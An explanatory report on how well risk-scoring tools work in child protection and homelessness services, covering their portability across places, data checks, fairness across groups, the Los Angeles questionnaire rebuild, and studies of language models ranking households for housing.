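In a project that began in 2016, researchers at the University of Southern California tested how well the design would work in California with less data. They built a trial model from child protection records alone and compared it with the state's SDM risk checklist. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model placed at highest risk, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group rated "very high" on the checklist. In the model's group, 29.5 percent had three or more further referrals, compared with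 12.7 percent in the checklist's group. Workers had filled in the checklist and could act on its result, which may have changed what happened to the families it rated highest. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Allegheny's unusually rich data are not essential.

### Checklists that travel on paper

A checklist is easier to move than a model, because an agency can copy the items and points without any data. Allegheny County says that about two-thirds of American states use some version of the SDM risk form, and that almost no manual tools have been validated locally. The county is defending a rival method, and SDM's developers sometimes revise their forms with local records. But a state can start using a form long before it has any such records.

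When van der Put and colleagues tested the California Family Risk Assessment in Rotterdam, they found an AUC of 0.693. That is close to the average of 0.686 that Zhu and colleagues found for tools of this kind, so items chosen for Californian families were of some use with Dutch ones. The result doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the checklist lost in the move, which researchers could measure only by using the same outcome and follow-up period in both places. An AUC also can't show whether the cut-off points suit Rotterdam.

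In 2022 Oregon replaced its Allegheny-inspired hotline algorithm with SDM, the opposite of the change most places have made. Yet in December 2025 StateScoop listed Oregon among the few states and localities that had adopted predictive models, without naming the tool. Either Oregon has since begun using such a model for another purpose, or the list includes the old one. The published reason for dropping the hotline algorithm was concern about racial bias, so the case is weak evidence that the design could not work outside Pennsylvania.

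### From Florida to Illinois

Illinois is a clearer case of failure. Eckerd, a non-profit that ran child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, developed a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback with the software company Mindshare. The tool compared open cases with those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. Eckerd's own staff then reviewed the cases it picked out, coached the caseworkers where they found poor practice, and checked that the agreed steps were taken. In testimony to Congress, Lindert (2016) reported no maltreatment deaths among the children Eckerd served in the three years after the programme began.

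That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because such deaths are rare. If a population of that size would normally see one every two years, it has about a 22 percent chance of going three years without any. Lindert acknowledged that an independent evaluation had yet to establish whether other places could get the same results. Eckerd, then called Eckerd Kids, was already preparing to introduce the tool in five more states and promised to tailor the model to each.

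Illinois dropped its $366,000 risk-prediction programme in December 2017. Its child welfare director, Beverly Walker, said the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Chronicle of Social Change, drawing on the *Chicago Tribune*'s investigation, said that alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. The software gave 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater probability of death or injury, but did not give a high rating to several children who later died, including two under the age of two whose families the agency had investigated repeatedly. The state had awarded the contract without competitive bids, under a director who had once run Florida's child welfare agency and had since resigned.

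Taken literally, those probabilities implied at least 3,690 deaths or injuries among the 4,100 children. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched the historical ones and were never probabilities, and that the wording on the Illinois screen was confusing until Eckerd corrected it. It added that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. But a caseworker who reads "90 percent" has no way of knowing that it measures resemblance. Resemblance is also a poor guide to risk when the outcome is this rare, because many toddlers with young mothers and earlier reports resemble a child who died, and nearly all of them live.

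Eckerd mostly blamed the data, and said the department had acknowledged multiple errors in what it supplied. The state's plans after cancelling the tool also suggest problems with the data. According to the Associated Press, the state wanted to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and was considering changing the law so it could keep records of unproven allegations. If those records had disappeared, a family with three earlier reports could appear to have none.

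The deaths of a few unflagged children do not settle whether the model was any good, since even a useful model that flags 3 percent of cases will miss some. Judging it would require knowing how many flagged and unflagged children came to serious harm, and Eckerd did not give those counts in its reply. The dispute does show that Illinois had faulty records, a number its staff could not interpret, and more alerts than they could handle. Eckerd stood by the model, and other states continued with it. In 2024, Rosholm and colleagues listed six that were using or testing the tool.

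### The portability trap

Eckerd added that it had always wanted trained reviewers, not frontline caseworkers, to use the scores. Hillsborough County had those reviewers, but in Illinois the alerts went to caseworkers, who worried about them but could do little in response. Part of what may have worked in Florida was a group of experienced people with time to read files, and adopting the software elsewhere does not provide such a group.

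This is an example of what Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues called the "portability trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). The trap is overlooking how a solution designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to programmers' useful habit of describing tasks in general terms so that code can be reused in many settings. Once someone has described child protection as sorting cases into high and low risk, it looks like lending or hiring, and a tool that sorts well in one setting seems ready for the next. That description leaves out who will act on the result, what they can do to a family, and what the people affected would consider fair.

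Their argument covers more than dataset shift. Suppose the receiving county retrains the model and it predicts local removals accurately. If a high score led to an offer of childcare in the first county but brings an investigator and a police officer in the second, a false alarm does much more harm in the second. A threshold that was fair in the first county would then be unfair in the second, however accurate the model. No statistical test on the second county's records would reveal this, because the difference is in what the agency does with the score.

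No two offices are alike and a county can't invent everything for itself, so an argument against moving tools between different offices may go too far. Larimer County's results are evidence against a general rule that tools can't be moved. But the model there had new weights and a team that discussed each score, and the developers of the Colorado tools had worked out with staff who should see the score and when. The warning applies most to the parts of a tool that people overlook when they adapt it.

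### Seven facts about a Danish child

Denmark has some of the most detailed records in the world, but when Rosholm and colleagues reduced a regression based on them to seven predictors, its AUC fell by only about two points, to 0.82. Two of the predictors are the numbers of referrals in the past six months and two years. Another two are the numbers of preventive services, such as a personal counsellor, in the past one and two years, and a fifth is whether such a service was still running. The last two are the number of removals in the past year and whether the child lives with at least one parent. Rosholm and colleagues suggest that countries without detailed records might therefore be able to use such models too.

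The finding supports a modest version of that idea. A country that keeps only basic child protection records may be able to predict its own removals reasonably well, as California's trial model also suggests. But the finding does not show that a Danish model would work abroad. The researchers split one country's referrals at random, keeping all children of the same mother together, and tested the model on the held-back part. Both parts therefore reflected the same Danish law and practice, and the same differences between municipalities, which other research has found to be considerable. A better test would train the model on all municipalities but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each. The spread of the results would show how much accuracy depends on the place.

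Another reason the seven facts work poorly elsewhere is that six of them record what Danish agencies have already done about a child or been told about one. A child who already has a counsellor and was removed last year is likely to be removed again, partly because the same authority is still following the same plan. Where agencies offer a counsellor to any family that asks, having one would be a much weaker predictor of removal.

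Those six facts are practically the same for all children new to the agency, so the short model can distinguish between them by little more than whether they live with a parent. Caseworkers also know least about these children. The fuller models did much better for them, and the additional data that caseworkers may not see helped most for this group. These data raised the best model's AUC for new children from 0.859 to 0.903, but only about 116 of the children were removed, so the difference is uncertain.

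Higher scores did correlate with other kinds of trouble. In 2018, the odds of becoming a victim of crime were 5.9 times as high for children in the top fifth of scores as for those in the bottom fifth. The pattern held among children for whom the agency had taken no action within four months, so removal cannot explain it. This is good evidence that the full model identifies Danish children in difficulty, but another country would have to gather its own evidence.

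### Washington's push to replicate

The American government now wants many more agencies to use predictive models. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, told the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) to expand states' use of them. The following month ACF met with 21 state and local agencies, and only four of the states represented had counties that used such models, according to StateScoop. In March 2026 ACF made its case for the models in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), which describes manual checklists as slow, open to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy", and predictive models as more accurate, more consistent and far less work.

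When ACF (2026) announced $6 million in grants in May, it quoted its head, Alex Adams, as saying that promising uses had been tested in counties and that the government wanted to scale them up to whole states. The research supports part of this. The Colorado and Northampton County trials found benefits, and the Colorado model's AUC of 0.76 is better than the average checklist's, although the two figures come from studies that measured different outcomes. But those trials tested particular models in particular counties, with staff trained to use them. Even a model built for one state has to work in very different counties, such as Denver and Douglas in Colorado.

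The grant rules partly address this. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) calls the projects a "proving ground" for replication across the country, and requires each agency to explain how it will recalibrate its model and whether its risk threshold suits the jurisdiction. The notice uses recalibration to mean re-examining the relative weights of the variables, which statisticians would call retraining. An agency that did only that might never check whether outcomes predicted at 20 percent happened 20 percent of the time. To the extent the law permits, the notice also forbids spending the money on diversity and equity activities, including research on them. Before planning a test of accuracy by race, an agency would be wise to ask whether the ban covers it.

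ACF chose ten recipients from 21 applications in August 2026. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot, due to begin on 30 September. Some will score hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma were also on the Danish researchers' list of states that had used or tested Rapid Safety Feedback, so they may already know something about imported tools. States that were not chosen can still claim back half of certain costs.

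FREOPP (2026), an American policy research group that supports these tools, says agencies can adopt them without a major technology overhaul because many successful models use information already in agency systems. Illinois's experience suggests that having this information does not ensure that a tool will work.

In December 2025, without waiting for the grants, Idaho planned to start a pilot the next month and go statewide in March. One part of the software would score new reports for risk, another would show supervisors scores and case histories, and a third would map a family's relationships faster than a manual search. Two months is long enough to find broken data links and confusing screens, but far too short to learn whether families with high scores come to harm. The state could have learned that in time only by scoring old referrals and checking what followed.

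*New data tools help children move to permanent homes sooner*, a January 2026 article from the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, describes a different project, in which software searched about 2,000 old case records for 52 "nationally recognized indicators". The software took about 30 minutes per record, compared with four hours for staff. The article does not mention the risk scores and gives no error rate for the indicators. Staff reviewed the results, and the department could use those reviews to count how often the software misread an Idaho caseworker's note.

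### Checks before and after the switch-on

An agency adopting a risk tool can first check whether the software links people to the right records. In Douglas County, the existing system linked a person to earlier records only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched. If a caller did not know a father's birthday, the score might leave out his history. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared this method with a more flexible one on 8,117 people named in referrals and reviewed every case where the two gave different results. The existing method did very well, but they found improvements, which the county adopted.

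Another check is whether the historical records include information the hotline didn't have at the time of the call. Investigators often add people to a referral after visiting the home, and the database may not show that they were added later. A model trained on these records will look more accurate in testing than it can be when a call comes in. An agency can test for this by running the model on live referrals for a while, storing the scores where no worker can see them, and comparing its accuracy with the figure from old records.

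The same silent run lets the agency compare predicted and actual outcomes at each score, for each office and each group of families, and count how many cases a threshold would send to its investigators each week. Allon Kalisher and Roseana Bess of Mathematica write in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that an agency should not use a model for serious decisions if it is poorly calibrated, works unevenly across groups or drifts over time. The standard is sound, though Mathematica sells help with such work.

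Agencies need to monitor a tool for drift for as long as they use it, because in five years a county can become as different from what it is now as it is from a neighbouring county. In Douglas County, software tracks the 100-day average of each of the 460 predictors and raises an alert if any average stays more than three standard deviations from its old level for 30 days. The team also recalculates the AUC every quarter. Some faults don't change the averages. In the builders' example, half the people in the records are men and someone accidentally swaps the codes for men and women, so the average stays at one half even though every person's sex is recorded wrongly.

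All these checks need enough outcomes, such as removals, and these can be few even when there are many referrals. The Danish test on all children had 52,649 referrals and about 1,760 removals, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC was 1.6 points wide. The test on children new to the agency had 17,778 referrals but only about 116 removals, and its interval was 8 points wide. A county with 400 referrals a year and the same removal rate as in the test on all children would have about 13 removals. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, so the county's interval would be about 25 points wide. After a year, the county could not tell an excellent model from a mediocre one.

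Calibration for a small community is just as hard to check. Suppose a model gives each of 40 children a year at a tribal agency a 20 percent chance of removal. If the model is right, about eight will be removed, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 12. If the true risk is 30 percent, the expected number is 12, so the agency could not tell from that count that the model was wrong. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 246 such children, or six years of referrals. The same problem appears in the larger Denver-area records, where Black children with high scores were an estimated 1.4 times as likely as other Black children to appear in a fatal or near-fatal case. The confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 3.87, so the score could be useless or very useful.

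The agency can pool several years or borrow cases from its neighbours, as Douglas County did. This narrows the interval, but the agency has to assume that the years or the neighbours are alike, which is part of what it was trying to check. Until it has enough cases of its own, the agency can at least show workers the interval along with the score, and have someone who knows the community read the files of the children the model ranks highest and lowest.

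## Homelessness services: one questionnaire for many communities

The Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, is a questionnaire that helps communities decide which homeless people to house first. Community Solutions, an American non-profit, and OrgCode, a Canadian consulting firm, created it in 2013. More than a thousand North American communities have used it, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025). Many people hide their problems when they answer it, even though a high score can lead to a home. Parents have more obvious reason to hide theirs in child protection, where a high score can lead to an investigation.

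### From answers to a place in the queue

American communities that receive federal homelessness funding must run a "coordinated entry" system, which assesses homeless people, ranks them and matches them to housing. According to the Non-Profit Housing Association of Northern California's *Coordinated Entry Systems Brief* (2026), the most vulnerable come first, usually people with several risk factors. An outreach worker, case manager or shelter employee, often with little training, reads out the questions from a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. The version for single adults has about 35 questions, and there are separate versions for families and young people. Some questions ask where the person sleeps and how long ago they last had a stable home. Others ask about emergency room visits, nights in jail, selling prescribed painkillers and exchanging sex for money. About two-thirds of the score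 comes from questions about health.

The points depend on what the person says, and nobody has to check the answers against a medical record. According to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year university project in Los Angeles, many communities used the total to decide what help people got. People with 8 or more points often got permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with services attached, and those with fewer got shorter-term help with rent or nothing. The researchers object that a score for how badly someone needs help does not show which kind of help would work. In Los Angeles, the threshold also did little to limit the number of people considered for supportive housing. More than 60 percent of the people assessed reached it, but only about 12 percent received supportive housing within two years.

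### Ray's interview

Ray, an invented example, is 58 and sleeps under an overpass. He goes to a drop-in centre for a shower, and an employee he has never met asks him the questions at a desk by the queue. To keep the arithmetic simple, each "yes" here is worth one point. Ray gets four points in total, for sleeping outside, his years without a home, a debt and a night in jail. He answers no to the questions in the table because he thinks a record of illness could put him back in hospital. Denise, an outreach worker, has visited him every week for seven months.

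| Question | Ray's answer | What Denise knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness? | No | She has driven him to a liver clinic |
| Mental health problem? | No | He has had two psychiatric stays this year |
| Lost housing through drink or drugs? | No | His last landlord evicted him over drinking |
| Attacked since becoming homeless? | No | Someone broke his jaw in March |
| Avoids getting help when ill? | No | He has twice sent an ambulance away |
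| **Total, with the other four points** | **4** | **9** |

The facts Denise knows about Ray would take him over the threshold, and she could enter each one on the form without any special intuition. But the county has to compare Ray with thousands of people she has never met, so she can be right that he is very ill and still be wrong that he should get priority over a woman across the city.

For CESTTRR, researchers interviewed about 30 workers and clients in 2021, and many described interviews like Ray's. Workers often asked the questions at the first meeting. One client had not realised that the questions were an assessment. Another thought that people moving into a new place might still be in shock and hold things back without knowing it. A worker with a private office said clients told her more than they told her colleagues in open cubicles. In an earlier survey of 45 workers, more than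 two-thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious obstacle, and 52 percent named clients' lack of trust. Stigma also gives people reasons to lie whoever the interviewer is, and someone who admits to selling medication is admitting to a crime.

### How well the scores predict, and for whom

The study behind Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) used records on 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016. It found problems with the questionnaire's reliability. The type of housing people had received significantly predicted whether they would return to homeless services, but their total scores did not.

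CESTTRR had far more data: 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people in Los Angeles between 2015 and 2018. The researchers linked the assessments to county records and looked for any of five adverse events in the next two years: a visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosed substance use disorder, or death. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

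It was also less accurate for some groups. The researchers converted each score into a predicted probability *p* of an adverse event and then calculated

generalised false negative rate = average of (1 − *p*) among people who had an event.

The rate was 54 percent for white clients, so the tool had given white clients who later had an event an average probability of 46 percent. The rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients, so Black clients who came to harm had received an average probability of only about 40 percent. This suggests that the tool lacked measurement invariance, since people who came to similar harm had received different scores. The missed cases in Los Angeles fell most heavily on Black people, who risked losing a home, whereas in Queensland it was false alarms that fell most heavily on Indigenous families.

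The size of the gap depends partly on which outcome is measured. If police book Black homeless people into jail more readily than white ones, some of the difference reflects policing rather than illness the questionnaire missed. A night in jail is still a harm, though, and the homeless people and service providers advising the project helped choose the outcomes.

Concealment could explain both the low accuracy and the racial gap, but so could honest answers to questions that predict little. A model using about 100 facts, including past use of county services, predicted the events fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. The model had an advantage because the same agencies recorded both the past contacts and the later events, and someone with three jail bookings is likely to have a fourth. Still, the comparison shows that the interview left out a lot of information that helps predict these events.

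### Who has someone to speak for them

Workers who distrust a score can argue for a client at a case conference, where agencies go through the list together. Los Angeles held these conferences weekly in its first coordinated entry pilot, on Skid Row, according to the Hilton Foundation's *Coordinated Entry System*. Denise could tell the meeting about Ray's liver and his broken jaw, and colleagues with other clients in mind could question her.

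Workers can also prepare clients for the questions. One told the CESTTRR interviewers about "helping a client increase their housing score" by explaining beforehand what the questions would cover, so that clients could "prepare their answers". This might give Ray time to decide that he can safely mention his liver, but it might also teach another client which answers earn points. The completed form doesn't show which happened, just as Queensland's forms didn't show when investigators had fitted their answers to a decision they had already made.

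Both responses help only people who have a worker. Suppose 40 people are as ill as Ray, all hide it and all score 4, but only ten have a worker like Denise. The county has ten flats, and the case conference gives them to those ten. The workers have corrected ten bad scores, and every flat has gone to someone in serious need. But the other 30 had no chance, and ten people who answered frankly and scored 9 must keep waiting.

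The rules can widen this gap. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) stopped treating the score as the main factor. Adults now needed either 8 points or the backing of a case conference, and their order could then depend on how long they had been homeless or in a programme. But they also had to be enrolled in a participating programme and, in most cases, have valid identification and proof of a social security number on file. Someone who sleeps under an overpass and loses his papers every time the city clears the camp will find these requirements very hard to meet without help.

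Discretion does not always favour the better-off, however. CESTTRR found that 51 percent of the people who received supportive housing between 2016 and 2018 were Black, a larger share than any of the score thresholds it examined would have selected. Something other than the score favoured Black clients, but the researchers had no data on what it was. A community could keep this flexibility and make it fairer by sending someone to get to know a random sample of low scorers who have no worker, then having the conference review them too.

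### Rewriting the questions in Los Angeles

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. According to CESTTRR, OrgCode said it had meant the tool to replace first come, first served, but that communities had not administered it as intended. OrgCode also thought arguments about the tool distracted from housing people, and it urged each community to choose its own approach. The change has been slow. Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) shows that Napa County, California, was still using the questionnaire more than four years later. MDHI's *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process*, a training page from the Denver area's homelessness agency, calls the questionnaire racially inequitable but says the agency can't change the questions because OrgCode owns them.

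Los Angeles chose to rebuild its tool for single adults. The CESTTRR researchers recruited an advisory board of about 20 people, of whom 73 percent had been homeless and 59 percent provided homeless services. A second group represented public agencies and funders.

The researchers first looked for the combination of old questions and weights that best predicted adverse events. The most accurate version had an AUC of 0.64. They then adjusted it to reduce racial gaps, which lowered the AUC to 0.60 but cut the gap in false negatives to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 for Latino clients. The adjusted version needed only nine questions. The two groups thought these left out important parts of people's lives, so they restored others, bringing the total to 19 with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

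The new weights follow from the chosen outcome, a list of events that includes jail bookings. It therefore makes sense that more than 24 hours in police custody in the past six months earns five points, while an overnight hospital stay earns one. But it also means that a man the police often detain can score higher than a sicker man they leave alone.

Board members rewrote the questions they found confusing or hurtful and tried them out in role-plays. Some questions now come with an assurance that a "yes" will not lead to punishment. Under the board's changes, workers should also wait until they know the person, find a private place, ask whether the person is comfortable with them, and offer a break after painful questions. But someone who waits longer for a score may also wait longer for housing. One worker wanted a month or two of contact before the interview, which Denise could offer Ray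 but a busy drop-in centre could not.

Eighteen case managers then tried the new form with 49 of their clients. Almost all the clients were comfortable with the process, and 55 percent of those who remembered the old questionnaire preferred the new one. One case manager had worked with two clients for over a year and still "learned new things about them", so a good form can add to what an experienced worker knows. But these clients already had a case manager, and the researchers paid them $60 each. The pilot did not test accuracy, and the AUC of 0.60 came from rescoring answers to the old wording. If clients answer the new wording more frankly, the tool could predict better, but scores would also rise and the old cut-offs would no longer fit.

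Los Angeles County has since adopted the form. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), from Los Angeles County Homeless Services and Housing, announces April 2026 sessions on a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults. The county can now compare people's answers on the new form with what later happens to them, for each group and type of interview setting.

### Asking a language model who should come first

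Frontline workers and homeless people interviewed for a 2023 study by Kuo and colleagues worried about bias in AI systems, according to Pokharel and colleagues. *Street-Level AI* used real questionnaire answers from St. Louis to test whether language models could do the ranking themselves.

The answers were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. They showed each model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a longer and more intensive programme than an emergency shelter. They did this for a random 40 percent of all pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a full ranking. Then they repeated the process. The table gives the rank correlation between the two runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

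| Households | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If two rankings have a correlation of 0.2, a household in the top tenth of one has only about a one in six chance of being in the top tenth of the other. The factors behind the models' rankings seemed to shift too. In the Llama rankings of families, living in a car had a slight effect in one direction in the first run and a clear effect in the opposite direction in the second. Questions that people had declined to answer also affected the rankings, so Ray's silence could have moved him up or down.

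The rankings had little or no positive correlation with VI-SPDAT scores, and some of Llama's correlations were negative. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the VI-SPDAT predicts poorly who will come to harm. The instructions also included household need but no direction to put the most vulnerable first, so a model could reasonably have chosen the household that would benefit most. Some of these researchers had found in earlier work that caseworkers sometimes do the same.

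Pokharel and colleagues also checked which ranking best predicted who received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.69, compared with about 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. The VI-SPDAT had an advantage in this comparison because the community used its scores when deciding who would get that help.

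Larger models did better on a simpler test. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten published pairs of households and repeated each question ten times. The models mostly gave the same answer each time for a given pair. But without a risk estimate, they favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as members of the public had done in an earlier experiment. The very low correlations come from small models that are now old, and a current model may be less erratic.

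A follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separated two kinds of consistency. One is agreement between runs. The other is whether the choices within a run fit together. If a model puts Ray ahead of Ana, Ana ahead of Tom, and Tom ahead of Ray, no ranking can respect all three choices. The researchers counted these loops and calculated

ζ = 1 − (loops found / most loops possible),

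so a model with no loops scores 1. Among 30 households the most loops possible is 1,120, and a model that produced 280 would score 0.75.

They tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency room patients. Llama had the fewest loops in every data set. Qwen's results were the most consistent from run to run, but it usually had the most loops. As the researchers added households, and so compared each household more times, agreement between runs rose but the rate of loops hardly changed. An agency that gets different rankings from two runs may therefore need more comparisons, but these won't fix a high rate of loops.

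An agency can run both checks without knowing what later happened to anyone, but neither can detect a mistake the model makes every time. A model that always gave the lowest rank to people who deny being ill, such as Ray, could pass both checks perfectly.
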